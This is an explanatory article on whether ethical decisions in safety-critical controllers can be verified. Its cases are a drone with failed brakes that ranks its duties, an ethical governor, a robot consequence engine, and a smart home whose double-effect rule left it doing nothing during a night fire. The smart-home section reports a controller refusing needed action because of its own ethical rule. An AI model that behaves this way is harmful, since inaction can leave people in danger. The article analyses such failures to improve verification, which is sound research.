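# Machine ethics for safety-critical control: can rule-based or learned decisions be verified for rare emergencies?

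## The question and the terms it needs

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. Safety-critical control is an older branch of engineering that deals with machines whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Both fields are concerned with the controller, the part of a system that turns readings of the situation into actions. Aircraft, cars and buildings increasingly contain controllers that act without waiting for a person. Some must act in emergencies, which are rare situations where normal plans have failed, time is short and serious harm is possible. It is an open question whether anyone can show in advance that such a controller will act acceptably, and the answer depends a good deal on what "show" and "acceptably" mean.

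### A brake failure on the runway

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft, or drone, whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. They drew up the case after discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Ahead of the drone, an aircraft with people on board is crossing the runway on a taxiway. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the manoeuvring area to the right. The drone can still steer. Turning left risks damaging the drone and the lights, turning right risks damaging the drone and hitting the staff member, and going straight on risks hitting the other aircraft.

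Most people would say "left" without much thought, but that answer depends on four questions: what is happening, what each action would lead to, which outcome is acceptable, and whether the machine will choose the action that leads to it. A machine can fail on any one of these while doing well on the rest.

The control program that Dennis and colleagues wrote polls a drone's sensors and treats everything as normal unless it has registered a complete brake failure. If a sensor misses the fault, the program continues with its ordinary take-off plan and never applies any ethical rules it contains.

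Knowing what each action would lead to requires prediction. In the prototype, the researchers handwrote a stand-in route planner for the scenario, which supplies the three routes and a list of what each one endangers. A planner in service would have to work out that list itself by estimating how far the drone will roll, whether the other aircraft will have cleared the runway by then, and whether the staff member is likely to step aside.

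Sensors and predictions cannot determine which outcome is acceptable. Hitting runway lights is clearly better than hitting a person. It is harder to choose between hitting one person on foot and hitting an aircraft with an unknown number of people aboard, and someone has to rank these outcomes before the brakes fail.

Whether the machine will choose the acceptable outcome is a question about software, and it is where mathematics helps most. A later paper on this approach, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports a proof that the program picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the drone has the facts wrong, the proof still holds, but the outcome may be terrible.

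An observer who sees only the behaviour can easily confuse these questions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have the wrong limit in memory, which is a mistake about what is happening. Or it may have worked out that speeding for a moment is the only way to avoid an accident, which involves a contestable judgement about which outcome is acceptable. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations. They argue that regulators sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did.

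### Three kinds of controller

A rule-based controller follows conditions and priorities people have written, such as "if the brakes have failed, discard the normal take-off routes". An optimised table is a stored list of the best action for each situation. Engineers make one by modelling how situations can develop, assigning a penalty to each bad outcome and each needless manoeuvre, and using a computer to find the action with the lowest expected penalty. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from data, such as recordings of human drivers, or from reward, a score it receives during training when things go well.

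All three depend on human judgement. In a rule-based controller, people choose the order of the rules, which anyone can read. In a table, they choose the costs. In a learned controller, they choose the examples and rewards, and an outsider who has only the finished network will have trouble identifying those choices.

Real systems mix these designs because each has different strengths. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of about thirty researchers and practitioners, describes a trade-off between explicit rules, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically scales better. One of its case studies is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Neural networks label the sonar images, an explicit behaviour tree manages the plan, and other components handle faults and monitor the vehicle as it runs.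 The drone on the runway also mixes designs. A rule-based program makes the high-level decision, and conventional control software, of a kind certification authorities already know, steers the aircraft along the chosen route.

When a system combines rules with learned components, a result about one part may not hold for the whole, because a flawless rule that acts on a wrong sonar label still sends the vehicle the wrong way. Research also covers the parts unevenly. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers that apply mathematically rigorous methods to autonomous robots and found that 31 applied them to a machine-learning component.

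### What a claim about a controller can mean

People who say that a controller "works" may have quite different claims in mind. Five terms keep the claims apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An exact statement of what the system must and must not do | "After a brake failure, never take a route that endangers a person if another route endangers only property." |
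| Verification | Showing that the system meets its specification | A computer goes through every combination of routes and finds none in which the program breaks the rule. |
| Validation | Showing that the specification says what people need | Pilots read the rule and ask whether an aircraft with passengers aboard counts as a person or as property. |
| Open-loop property | A property of one decision: given this input, the controller gives that output | Given a brake failure and these three routes, the output is "turn left". |
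| Closed-loop property | A property of the controller and the physical world acting on each other over time | At whatever taxiing speed the brakes fail, the drone comes to rest without hitting anyone. |

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish verification, which checks whether a system has been implemented correctly, from validation, which checks whether the correct system has been implemented. Successful verification does not help with validation, because a program can follow a badly written rule perfectly, and an automated check against that rule will find no error.

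Many specifications consist of an assumption and a guarantee that applies only while the assumption holds. For example, engineers might guarantee that a drone stays on the runway, assuming its position sensor is accurate to within a metre.

Open-loop properties are easier to check, since the checker needs only the controller and a range of inputs. A closed-loop property also depends on tyre grip, the delay between command and movement, and what the staff member does next, and somebody has to model all of these. A controller can satisfy either kind of property and violate the other. "Turn left" may be the right output, but the drone may still crash because it is already going too fast to make the turn. A controller may also give a poor output at one instant, correct it a tenth of a second later and do no harm.

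### Where the ethics sits

The philosopher James Moor supplied the best-known terms for describing machines as ethical agents. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguishes four kinds. Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically safety, built into their design. Examples include devices that warn pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information themselves and can resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

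For emergency control, the useful distinction is between implicitly and explicitly ethical systems. In an implicitly ethical system, engineers make the moral judgement during design and the machine carries out the result. An explicitly ethical system compares its options against an ethical standard when it has to act, although people still supply the standard. Dennis and Fisher see a need for explicit systems because designers find it increasingly hard to decide in advance what would be right in every situation a machine may meet. Moor called explicit ethical robots futuristic in 2007, but researchers had at least described candidates by 2020, when *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues) collected 49 papers on 48 machines with some explicit sensitivity to ethical considerations.

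Moor concedes that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that his scheme does not separate machines by how they work, and that he never defines "agent", so one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent. An optimised table is hard to classify because it contains no statement about ethics, yet somebody had to decide how many needless manoeuvres are worth one avoided collision.

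Designs can also be classified by where their ethical content comes from, a scheme Allen and colleagues introduced in *Artificial morality* (2005). Top-down designs apply an ethical theory or principles to each decision. Bottom-up designs learn acceptable behaviour from data. Hybrids combine the two; a system might learn from people how much they value various outcomes and then apply a fixed principle to those values. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a recent hybrid. Its agent uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and an ethics module infers moral obligations from explicit reasons and holds the agent's behaviour to them. Part of the motive is philosophical, because putting a number on outcomes, as a reward does, fits consequentialism. This is the view that only the consequences of an act make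 it right or wrong, which many moral philosophers reject.

These labels match the three kinds of controller only roughly. Rule-based controllers are usually top-down. A learned controller may be bottom-up, but if engineers derive its reward from a principle and the network learns the behaviour, it is hard to say which label fits. Verification depends on whether the ethical content ends up in a readable form. Dennis and Fisher expect existing methods to work on learned rules if the system stores them explicitly. For purely bottom-up systems, they expect the problems already found with neural networks, where conclusions are probabilistic and hold only under strong assumptions.

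### Why emergencies are hard for every method

Data on rare emergencies are scarce. Recorded traffic used to train a network contains an enormous number of ordinary lane changes but hardly any brake failures with a pedestrian in the way. Simulation can supply more failures, but mostly ones its designers thought of. Scarcity also makes it hard to judge a finished machine by its record, because a fleet has to travel very far before it meets enough emergencies to support a conclusion.

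Emergencies also tend to fall outside a system's operating conditions, the situations that engineers design it for and make claims about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* observes that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits, and that leaving them can invalidate earlier verification. An emergency often begins when a system leaves these limits, for example because the brakes fail or another pilot ignores the rules of the air. A rule-based controller may have no rule for the emergency, the model behind a table may omit it, and a network has to extrapolate from examples that do not resemble it. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designer knows every context in advance, even though their paper's title refers to unforeseen circumstances.

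There may also be no agreed right answer. Philosophers have long argued over trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Dennis and Fisher point out that small changes in how the story is told shift people's judgements, and that populations disagree on the answers. A tester then has no correct output to compare with the machine's. Because people disagree, Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, would rather judge a robot by the justifications it gives. That might work for a machine that hands out disaster relief, but in a runway emergency the justification would come too late to prevent a collision. Engineers could, however, ask for justifications beforehand in simulated cases.

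Some authors conclude that machines should not act on their own where people have reached no consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. The drone is an example, because if it does nothing, it continues straight towards the aircraft with people in it.

The traditional approach is to hand the decision to a human, but there is seldom time for that in an emergency. Fisher and colleagues describe a level of automation at which operators may safely turn their attention away but must still intervene on request. They also wrote in 2020 that responsibility passes to the human when a self-driving car has a failure in a dangerous situation. A person who has been looking elsewhere would have a few seconds to understand the situation and choose, and a robotaxi may have nobody in the driving seat.

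### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers can still gather evidence in several ways. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats proof, the search for failures and run-time monitoring within a single framework. A machine's record in service provides further evidence.

- A proof shows by mathematics that a property holds throughout a model of the system, often by model checking, in which a computer explores every state that the model can reach.
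- A search for failures, for which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review the algorithms, looks in simulation for situations that break the system, and an empty search does not show that none exist.
- Run-time monitoring relies on a simple component that watches the main controller in service and overrides it when a safety limit is near.
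- An operating record is a count of what the machine has done in the real world, crashes and near misses included, over a known distance or number of hours.

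## A drone that ranks its duties when its plans fail

Dennis and colleagues designed the program for the drone with failed brakes so that a computer could check its choices. They presented it at a conference in 2013 and published a fuller account in a journal in 2016. The rules are short enough that a reader can work out by hand what the drone will do and see how much of that the proof covers.

### How the agent chooses a plan

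The drone's high-level program is a belief-desire-intention agent, a common design for software that pursues goals while its information keeps changing. Its beliefs are its current information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is working on now. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger (such as a new goal), a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body (a list of steps). Under one plan, if the goal is to complete the mission and the drone has polled its sensors, found no problems and received a route, it follows that route.

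The drone does not use ethical reasoning while such plans work. Dennis and colleagues assume that the ordinary plans are acceptable and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air, aviation's counterpart of traffic law. This is a reasonable assumption for a research prototype. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites a project in which researchers encoded the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules and verified that an agent always followed them.

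Ethical reasoning starts when the agent has no plan for its goal, or has tried one without achieving the goal. To detect the second case, the researchers' programming language, Ethan, records every plan the agent uses and prevents it from reusing a plan for the same goal. Once the agent has no unused plans for the goal, it sends the goal and the duties that apply to a separate planner. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the duties it might breach. The agent then picks the least bad plan using its ranking of the duties, which the researchers preferred to keep inside the agent rather than share with the planner.

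The drone's four general duties, from most to least serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. What counts as a breach depends on the situation, since moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the drone is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. The designers therefore write a separate list of bad outcomes for each phase of flight and rank each outcome, with higher numbers for more serious breaches.

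When comparing two plans, the agent prefers the one whose gravest possible breach of duty has the lower rank. If those ranks are equal, it prefers the plan that might breach fewer duties at that rank, and if the counts are also equal, it compares the next rank down. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses essentially the same rule and gives a formula for it. If V_k(p) is the number of duties of rank k that plan p would breach, then plan p is better than plan q when V_k(p) < V_k(q) at the highest rank k where the two counts differ.

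### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues tried the agent on three scenarios, with these plans and labels.

| Emergency | Plan | Duties it might breach, with ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Airport hardware (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Brake failure | Turn right | People (3), own aircraft (1) |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | Manned aircraft (4) |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
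| Erratic intruder | Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) |
| Erratic intruder | Emergency landing | Collision with aircraft (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Low fuel | Land in a field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
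| Low fuel | Land in a field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |

After the brake failure, the drone turns left because the gravest breach under that plan ranks 2, compared with 3 for turning right and 4 for going straight on. Going straight on would breach only one duty, while turning either way would breach two, but the number of breaches matters only when the gravest ranks are equal. If something blocked the left side, the drone would turn right, towards the member of staff, because hitting one person ranks as less grave than hitting an aircraft with people aboard.

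In the second scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on while the drone is cruising. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the drone turns right and waits for the manoeuvre to take effect, but the intruder keeps coming. The library contains only another right turn, so the agent calls the ethical planner and gets three plans: turning left, making an emergency landing and returning to base. The gravest breach in turning left has rank 2, compared with rank 4 for the other two plans, so the drone tries it first. The intruder matches that turn as well. The remaining plans each have one breach at rank 4, but only the emergency landing also has one at rank 3, so the drone returns to base and escapes.

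When fuel is low, the drone rules out the field with people at rank 5. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, and the road wins at rank 3. The road would beat the field with power lines however one ranked those duties, because a landing among the power lines endangers everything that a landing on the road endangers, and more. The only value judgement that affects the result is that people matter more than infrastructure.

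The code printed for the brake failure in the 2013 paper reverses the ranks described here, with 4 for the drone itself, 3 for airport hardware, 2 for people and 1 for a manned aircraft. With those numbers, turning left would cause breaches at ranks 4 and 3, turning right at 4 and 2, and going straight on only at 1. An agent using them would drive straight at the manned aircraft. Its second choice would be to turn right, towards the member of staff, and its last would be to turn left, towards the runway lights.

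This looks like a mistake in the write-up. The paper's text gives the ranks in the right order, the listing for the intruder agrees with the text, and the paper reports that the agent chose to turn left. Dennis gives the same outcome in later slides. The formal definition of the ordering also has an error in its first clause, which compares the second plan's breaches with each other when the intended comparison must be with the first plan's. Neither error is evidence about the program that the researchers ran.

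### What the computer checked

Model checkers usually explore a simplified model of a system, and someone then has to argue that the model resembles the real system. Dennis and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder, which steps through the possible executions of the agent program itself. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, note that the tool examines the code the agent will later run, and that doing this beforehand avoids slowing the agent down in service.

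For the intruder scenario, the researchers let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point. Any plan could then succeed or fail, and the checker explored every order in which the agent might try its plans. They verified four properties. Below, □ means "always in the future" and B means "the agent believes". The duties are φ₁, the turn-right rule; φ₂, the 500-foot rule; φ₃, not hitting objects on the ground; and φ₄, not hitting an aircraft.

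| Property | In words |
|---|---|
| □(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)) | If the chosen plan breaches the turn-right rule, every untried plan breaches at least one of the four duties. |
| □(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)) | If it breaches the 500-foot rule, every untried plan breaches that rule or one of the two collision duties. |
| □(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄)) | If it risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan risks that or hitting an aircraft. |
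| □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate(φ₄)) | If it risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan does too. |

Each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to verify on a desktop computer. The checker explored only 54 states because the model reduces the encounter to a few facts, such as whether the intruder is there and which plans the agent has tried.

Together, the properties rule out the serious error of risking a collision with an aircraft when an untried plan would only break a traffic rule. They do not test how the agent breaks ties. Suppose that, after the failed left turn, the agent had chosen the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing breaches φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, while the return to base, the only plan left untried, breaches only φ₄. All four properties would still hold even though the agent had picked the worse plan. Dennis and colleagues write that similar properties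 can show that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

The check can catch wrongly entered ranks only if someone writes down the intended order separately and the properties are based on it. If a programmer entered the brake-failure ranks upside down, properties written from the intended ranking would expose the mistake, because the drone would be heading for an aircraft while an untried plan endangered only lights and the drone. Properties generated from the ranks in the code would pass because they would contain the same mistake.

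Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists three ways the team varied the situation for the checker. The first two kept the plans fixed and varied either whether they succeeded, as with the intruder, or which were available. The third and most general used anonymous plans and tried every combination of breached duties, which tests the choosing mechanism whatever the plans are.

The team used the second method for an emergency landing and confirmed that the drone would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and Fisher count this as a check on the ethical rules themselves, since it compares the ranking's results with what the designers wanted. Those results depend heavily on the labels. The detailed labels of 2013 let the ranking separate the road from the field with power lines, but their later version of the landing labels both simply as risks to property,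 so the ranking can no longer separate them.

Dennis and colleagues called their verification preliminary. They had to add beliefs and rules to the agent solely to state the properties, which they considered undesirable because such additions can affect how a program runs. They also left open how well the method would scale to larger agents.

### What lies outside the proof

The proof covers only what the agent does after it receives a list of labelled plans. The handwritten planner supplied that list in all three scenarios, and the agent cannot choose a route that the planner leaves out. The proof would still hold if the planner missed a gap between the runway lights wide enough for the drone.

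The labels matter even more. Suppose the planner overlooks the staff member and marks the right turn only as a risk to the drone. The most serious rank for turning right then falls from 3 to 1, below the 2 for turning left, so the drone turns right and hits the staff member. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found the same weakness across the field. The systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or had someone supply it in the right form, and then concentrated on reasoning from it.

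The model also does not represent the passage of time. In the intruder scenario, the drone turns right, waits, turns left, waits again and heads for base while another aircraft approaches head-on. The checker verifies that the agent would try these plans in the right order, but not that it would have time for a third attempt. That depends on speeds and distances, which the proof leaves out.

Finally, the agent must always be in exactly one of the contexts that its designers foresaw. Dennis and colleagues note that if two contexts overlap, one might rank duty A below duty B and the other rank duty A below duty C. The agent then cannot compare a plan that breaches B with one that breaches C. For unfamiliar places, they propose as future work a second agent that represents the context. An airport's agent, for instance, could send an arriving drone information about which outcomes count there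 as harming people.

### Strict ranking and its critics

Even if every plan is labelled correctly, the ordering can be disputed. Dennis and colleagues label a plan as breaching a duty even if it only risks a breach, and they ignore the degree of the breach. Suppose landing at one site carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person and no other danger, while landing at another would certainly destroy the drone but nobody is nearby. The first plan is labelled "people" and the second "own aircraft", so the drone takes the second and is destroyed. Some people would accept that result for a cheap drone, though engineers routinely accept risks of that size to people.

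The agent's choice is harder to defend in a second example, where one landing has an even chance of hitting a person but saves the drone, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person but destroys the drone. The rule is meant to put people first, but both plans carry the label "people", so they tie at the top and the agent then compares the damage to itself. It chooses the landing with an even chance of hitting someone because that landing saves the drone.

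The planner could avoid this by omitting the label when a risk is small enough. A cut-off of one in ten thousand gives sensible results in both examples. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and the proof does not cover it because it is in the planner. The planner would also ignore a risk just below the cut-off, even though a slightly larger one would outweigh any amount of property.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, make the general criticism that ranked plans of this kind assume actions have certain outcomes. Their own planner uses probabilities. For each possible outcome of a decision, it checks whether another choice would foreseeably have been better according to some moral theory. It then prefers the course of action least likely to lead to an outcome where that is the case. Stakeholders can still rank the moral theories by priority.

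There is also a serious case for strict ranking. The usual alternative is to give every harm a number and add them up, but Kolker and colleagues show how this can go wrong. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuitions. Under a strict ranking, no number of broken runway lights outweighs harm to a person. The designer also only has to say which of two harms is worse, not by how much, and in a rare emergency there may be no data from which to estimate a probability anyway.

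Rankings also need no list of exceptions. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an attacker who asks a program where someone is. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program gives a false answer, even though nobody wrote a rule permitting lies to attackers. It still records the lie as a breach. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can find the two priorities that produced it.

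These arguments work well against arbitrary weights, but they do not resolve the second landing example, where both plans get the same label even though their odds of harm are very different. Splitting "people" into probable and remote harm would fix that case and keep the ranking, though it would require agreement on more categories. Weighting each harm by its probability would also fix it, but would bring numbers back into the decision.

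Dennis and Fisher also describe a middle course, GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson that learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. To compare two options, it scores both on each ethical feature, takes the differences and looks up which option that pattern favours. A large loss of privacy can then outweigh a slight gain in safety, even though safety usually comes first. This method handles differences of degree better than a strict ranking, but it is harder to read. A version for a care robot needed 13 regions to cover its eight features.

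Whichever scheme the designers use, someone has to judge whether its answers are acceptable. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate, which compares the machine's preferred action with an ethicist's choice in the same dilemma. Such a test can easily miss the tie-breaking problem above unless it includes two plans with the same label and very different risks.

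### Forbidding plans, or simulating them

One predecessor of the ranked-duty agent was the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey describes the governor as a separate module that intercepts commands from the weapon's main decision-making system. If a command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence in logical form and tests it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the command if any prohibition is violated or any obligation is unmet. If the command passes, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

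A veto is a sensible safeguard when doing nothing is fairly safe, as it often is for a weapon that holds its fire. It would be useless on the runway, where all three routes breach some duty. A governor that treated the duties as prohibitions would reject every route, and the drone would keep rolling towards the other aircraft. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the agent break a duty when every alternative is worse. Like the drone, the governor depends on good information. Arkin and colleagues say their major assumptions include the system's ability to tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war, and their case studies supply that information in advance.

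Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a different approach with their consequence engine, which simulates each available action before choosing one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the original experiments. A small wheeled robot heads for a target while other robots, standing in for humans, move towards a hole. The robot can save a "human" by approaching it, because the "human" will turn to avoid a collision. In the simplest version, the outcome for a human scores 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If the humans are equally safe under every action, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the humans. With one human to protect, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

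For the proof, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine to give humans strict priority over the robot. They then tested its choices without a physical setting, using a checker that supplied four abstract actions and tried every combination of four outcomes for each. The engine always respected the priorities, so it never chose an action that would let a human fall unless every other action would too.

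The team also placed the engine in a simple simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might step towards it. They proved that neither human falls if the robot has registered the danger and has a clear path. But the second human still fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal, and by the time the second human was in danger, the hole lay between them. Dennis and colleagues attribute the figure to their crude grid and do not offer it as an estimate for real robots. The proof about rescues covers the robot and its grid world together, but it often did not apply to the second human because the robot had no clear path. The earlier test of the engine by itself established an open-loop property, that each choice respects the priorities, which did not prevent a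 poor closed-loop result. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave it with no good move later.

Dennis and colleagues themselves criticise strict priority. If humans always come first, a robot may not move slightly too close to a person even to save itself from destruction. The researchers would like to rank a terrible outcome for the robot as worse than a trivial one for a human, but their language cannot express this ranking.

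### Verified agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has extended these ideas but still depends on labels. Drechsler and Plump want to use ranked properties both while an AI system is being developed and when it acts. They show the ranking in a short C program but report no proof of the program itself. Unlike the drone's scheme, theirs reports when plans tie at every rank and the ethical rules cannot decide, so that a person can step in or designers can add a rule. A drone on a runway would have no time for either and would still need a fallback.

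The other addition is a class of hard rules that override all the ranked ones. In Drechsler and Plump's illustrative table, non-discrimination is a hard rule, while protecting life is only the highest-ranked property. In their example, a program accepts a minor inconvenience to avoid discriminating, which seems right. But the same rule would make the program let someone die if the only way to save them involved a discriminatory criterion. Drechsler and Plump do not present the table as a correct ethics, and they concede that a total order may be too rigid.

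They also summarise two other projects. Priya and Rao (2025) combine a logic of obligation and permission with a logic of time, and use automated theorem proving to check properties such as fairness in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith (2026) study an autonomous aircraft, a case closer to the drone. They classify its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse its behaviour when the surroundings change or other agents are present. This addresses part of what was missing from the work on the 2013 agent, which assumed that every context was fixed and known. But they check an abstract model, so an engineer relying on the result would also have to show that the aircraft's software behaves as the model does.

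## A smart home whose rule forbade evacuation in a fire

The drone always has a plan because it picks the least bad one on its list. Other ethical principles test each action separately, so every action can fail. Dennis and her colleagues ran into this with a smart home whose controller could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. They meant it to do both if a fire broke out at night, but it would not evacuate. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) trace the refusal to the cost of 1 they had given the lights for electricity, against a benefit of 10 for people being safe.

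Smoke detectors can already alert the emergency services or trigger other devices in the home (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025). A simple rule that turned on the lights whenever the smoke detector went off would have lit the way out. The smart home instead passed every action through an ethical reasoner, whereas the drone used ethical reasoning only after its ordinary plans had failed.

### The principle and the model

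The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, accepts harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as the aim or the means. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, compare the usual trolley problem with a version in which the bystander pushes a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Many people judge the two cases differently, and only the second plan requires the trolley to hit someone.

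Researchers have written several formal versions of the principle. For example, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses increasingly strong versions in a modal logic. The smart home used the version in HERA, a software library that can judge the same situation by several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presented the library. Juno, the program that ran the house, puts HERA inside a belief-desire-intention agent like the drone's.

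The model gives each consequence a mechanism, which specifies when it occurs, and a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Dennis and Fisher present this simplified version.

| Consequence | Mechanism | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lights are on | The house turns them on | −1 |
| People can see | The lights are on or it is daylight | Not stated |
| People leave the house | The house attempts an evacuation and people can see | Not stated |
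| People are safe | They leave the house or there is no danger in it | 10 |
| There is danger in the house | Not stated | Not stated |

The model also lists the intended result of each action. The house turns on the lights so that they will be on, and attempts an evacuation so that people will leave.

HERA uses a "but-for" test to decide whether one thing is a means to another. Under this test, X causes Y if both occur and Y would not have occurred without X. The software checks this by setting X to false, recalculating everything that depends on it and seeing whether Y is still true.

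### The plan against the five conditions

Suppose a fire breaks out at night and the smart home evaluates turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. Without the missing mechanism for danger, the fire creates no danger, so people count as safe wherever they are. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, supplies the obvious mechanism, that a fire means danger in the house. The table below adds it and provisionally sets every missing utility to zero.

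| Condition | Result for the plan |
|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Passes, since neither action has a cost of its own |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Fails, since the house intends the lights to be on (−1) |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Fails, since the intended consequences are worth −1 and 0 |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Fails, since the lights (−1) are a means to safety (10) |
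| 5. The consequences are good overall | Passes, since −1 + 10 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, and the but-for test supports this. Without the lights, people cannot see to leave, so they are not safe. The lights therefore count as a bad means to a good end. The size of the bad effect is irrelevant, so the plan would still fail if that effect were a thousandth of a unit and safety were worth a million.

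Dennis and Fisher do not mention that the printed model also fails the second and third conditions. They state the second condition as "at least zero" in words and "greater than zero" in symbols, but −1 fails both versions.

The house could also attempt an evacuation in the dark, which gets nobody out, or turn on the lights without evacuating, which only uses electricity. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, says that Juno defaults to "do nothing" if the reasoner permits no action. Doing nothing does not violate the principle, because refraining has no direct consequences to judge in HERA's models. HERA's utilitarian reasoner, which adds up the utilities, would choose to turn on the lights and evacuate, because that scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0.

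Doing nothing is often a reasonable default. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describe a house that could switch on a video game to keep a child quiet while the mother wraps Christmas presents. They count playing the game as bad for the child, so the principle of double effect rules out using it for that purpose, and the house does nothing. The worst result there is a noisy child, but in a fire the same default leaves people in a burning building.

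### The missing value for leaving the house

The utility of people leaving the house is missing from the printed model. Dennis's slides set it at −1. In the 2021 account of Juno, leaving has a small penalty by default, which drops to zero in a fire.

Either value would stop the house from evacuating even at noon, when it does not need the lights. At −1, leaving is an intended harm and a means to safety, so the plan fails the second, third and fourth conditions. At zero, the plan still fails the third, because its only intended consequence, leaving, is not good. If leaving had a positive value, evacuating by day would pass every condition, and at night only the lights would block it. A positive value fits Dennis and Fisher's account best. Since they call their example simplified, the program they ran may have contained a value or an intention that the paper omits.

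### Moving the cost downstream

The Juno team could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of zero, and "electricity consumed" would have a utility of −1. If they set "electricity consumed" to false but leave the lights on, people still escape, so the electricity use is a side effect and the plan meets the fourth condition.

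In the printed model, however, this repair is not enough, because both intended consequences are now worth zero and the plan still fails the third condition. It also fails the second condition if one follows its formula rather than its wording. The designers would have to add safety itself as an intended consequence.

Dennis and colleagues had already devised a method that could do this, for a reasoner based on Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. Designers list the system's overall goals, and Juno assumes that any action that causes a goal is intended to achieve it. If they used the same method here and made safety the goal, both the lights and the evacuation would be aimed at a goal worth 10. The plan would then pass all five conditions, provided that leaving the house did not itself have a negative value.

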